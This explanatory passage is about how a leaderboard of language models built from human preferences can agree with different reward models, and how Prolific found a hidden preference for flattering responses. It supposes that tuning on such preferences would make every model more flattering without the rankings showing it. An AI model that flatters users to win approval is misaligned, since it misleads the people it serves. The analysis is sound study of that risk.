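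Two groups can rank language models the same way even if their preferences would produce different reward models. Suppose two language models each write a long answer half the time and a short answer otherwise. One group always prefers long answers, and another always prefers short ones. The language models tie in both groups, so weighting the groups differently cannot change the ranking. But a reward model trained on the first group's choices would score long answers higher, and one trained on the second group's choices would score short answers higher.

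Prolific found that a model ranking concealed a preference for flattery. It used a language model to score responses for flattery and other features, then recalculated the ranking with the effects of flattery, length and unfounded confidence removed. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.99 with the old one. Yet after Prolific accounted for each model's overall quality, each additional standard deviation of flattery raised a response's odds of winning by 12%.

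A reward model that learned this preference would score the more flattering response 0.11 points higher. If β is 3, tuning would multiply the odds of that response by 1.4. If all developers tuned their models this way, every model could become more flattering without changing the leaderboard rankings.

The effect looked larger, at 1.33, before Prolific adjusted for the models' overall quality. Prolific attributes most of the difference to weak models that happen to flatter. That explanation is puzzling because flattery by weak models should make flattering responses win less often.

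A developer could use a population-weighted ranking to check a reward model. They would have the reward model score the responses in the conversations behind the ranking, then compare each language model's average score with its place in the ranking. A large discrepancy would suggest that the reward model departs from the population's preferences, though a close match could still hide errors of the kind described above. Outside researchers can recalculate HUMAINE's ranking with other weights, but they cannot run this check or train a reward model on its conversations because Prolific does not release them.
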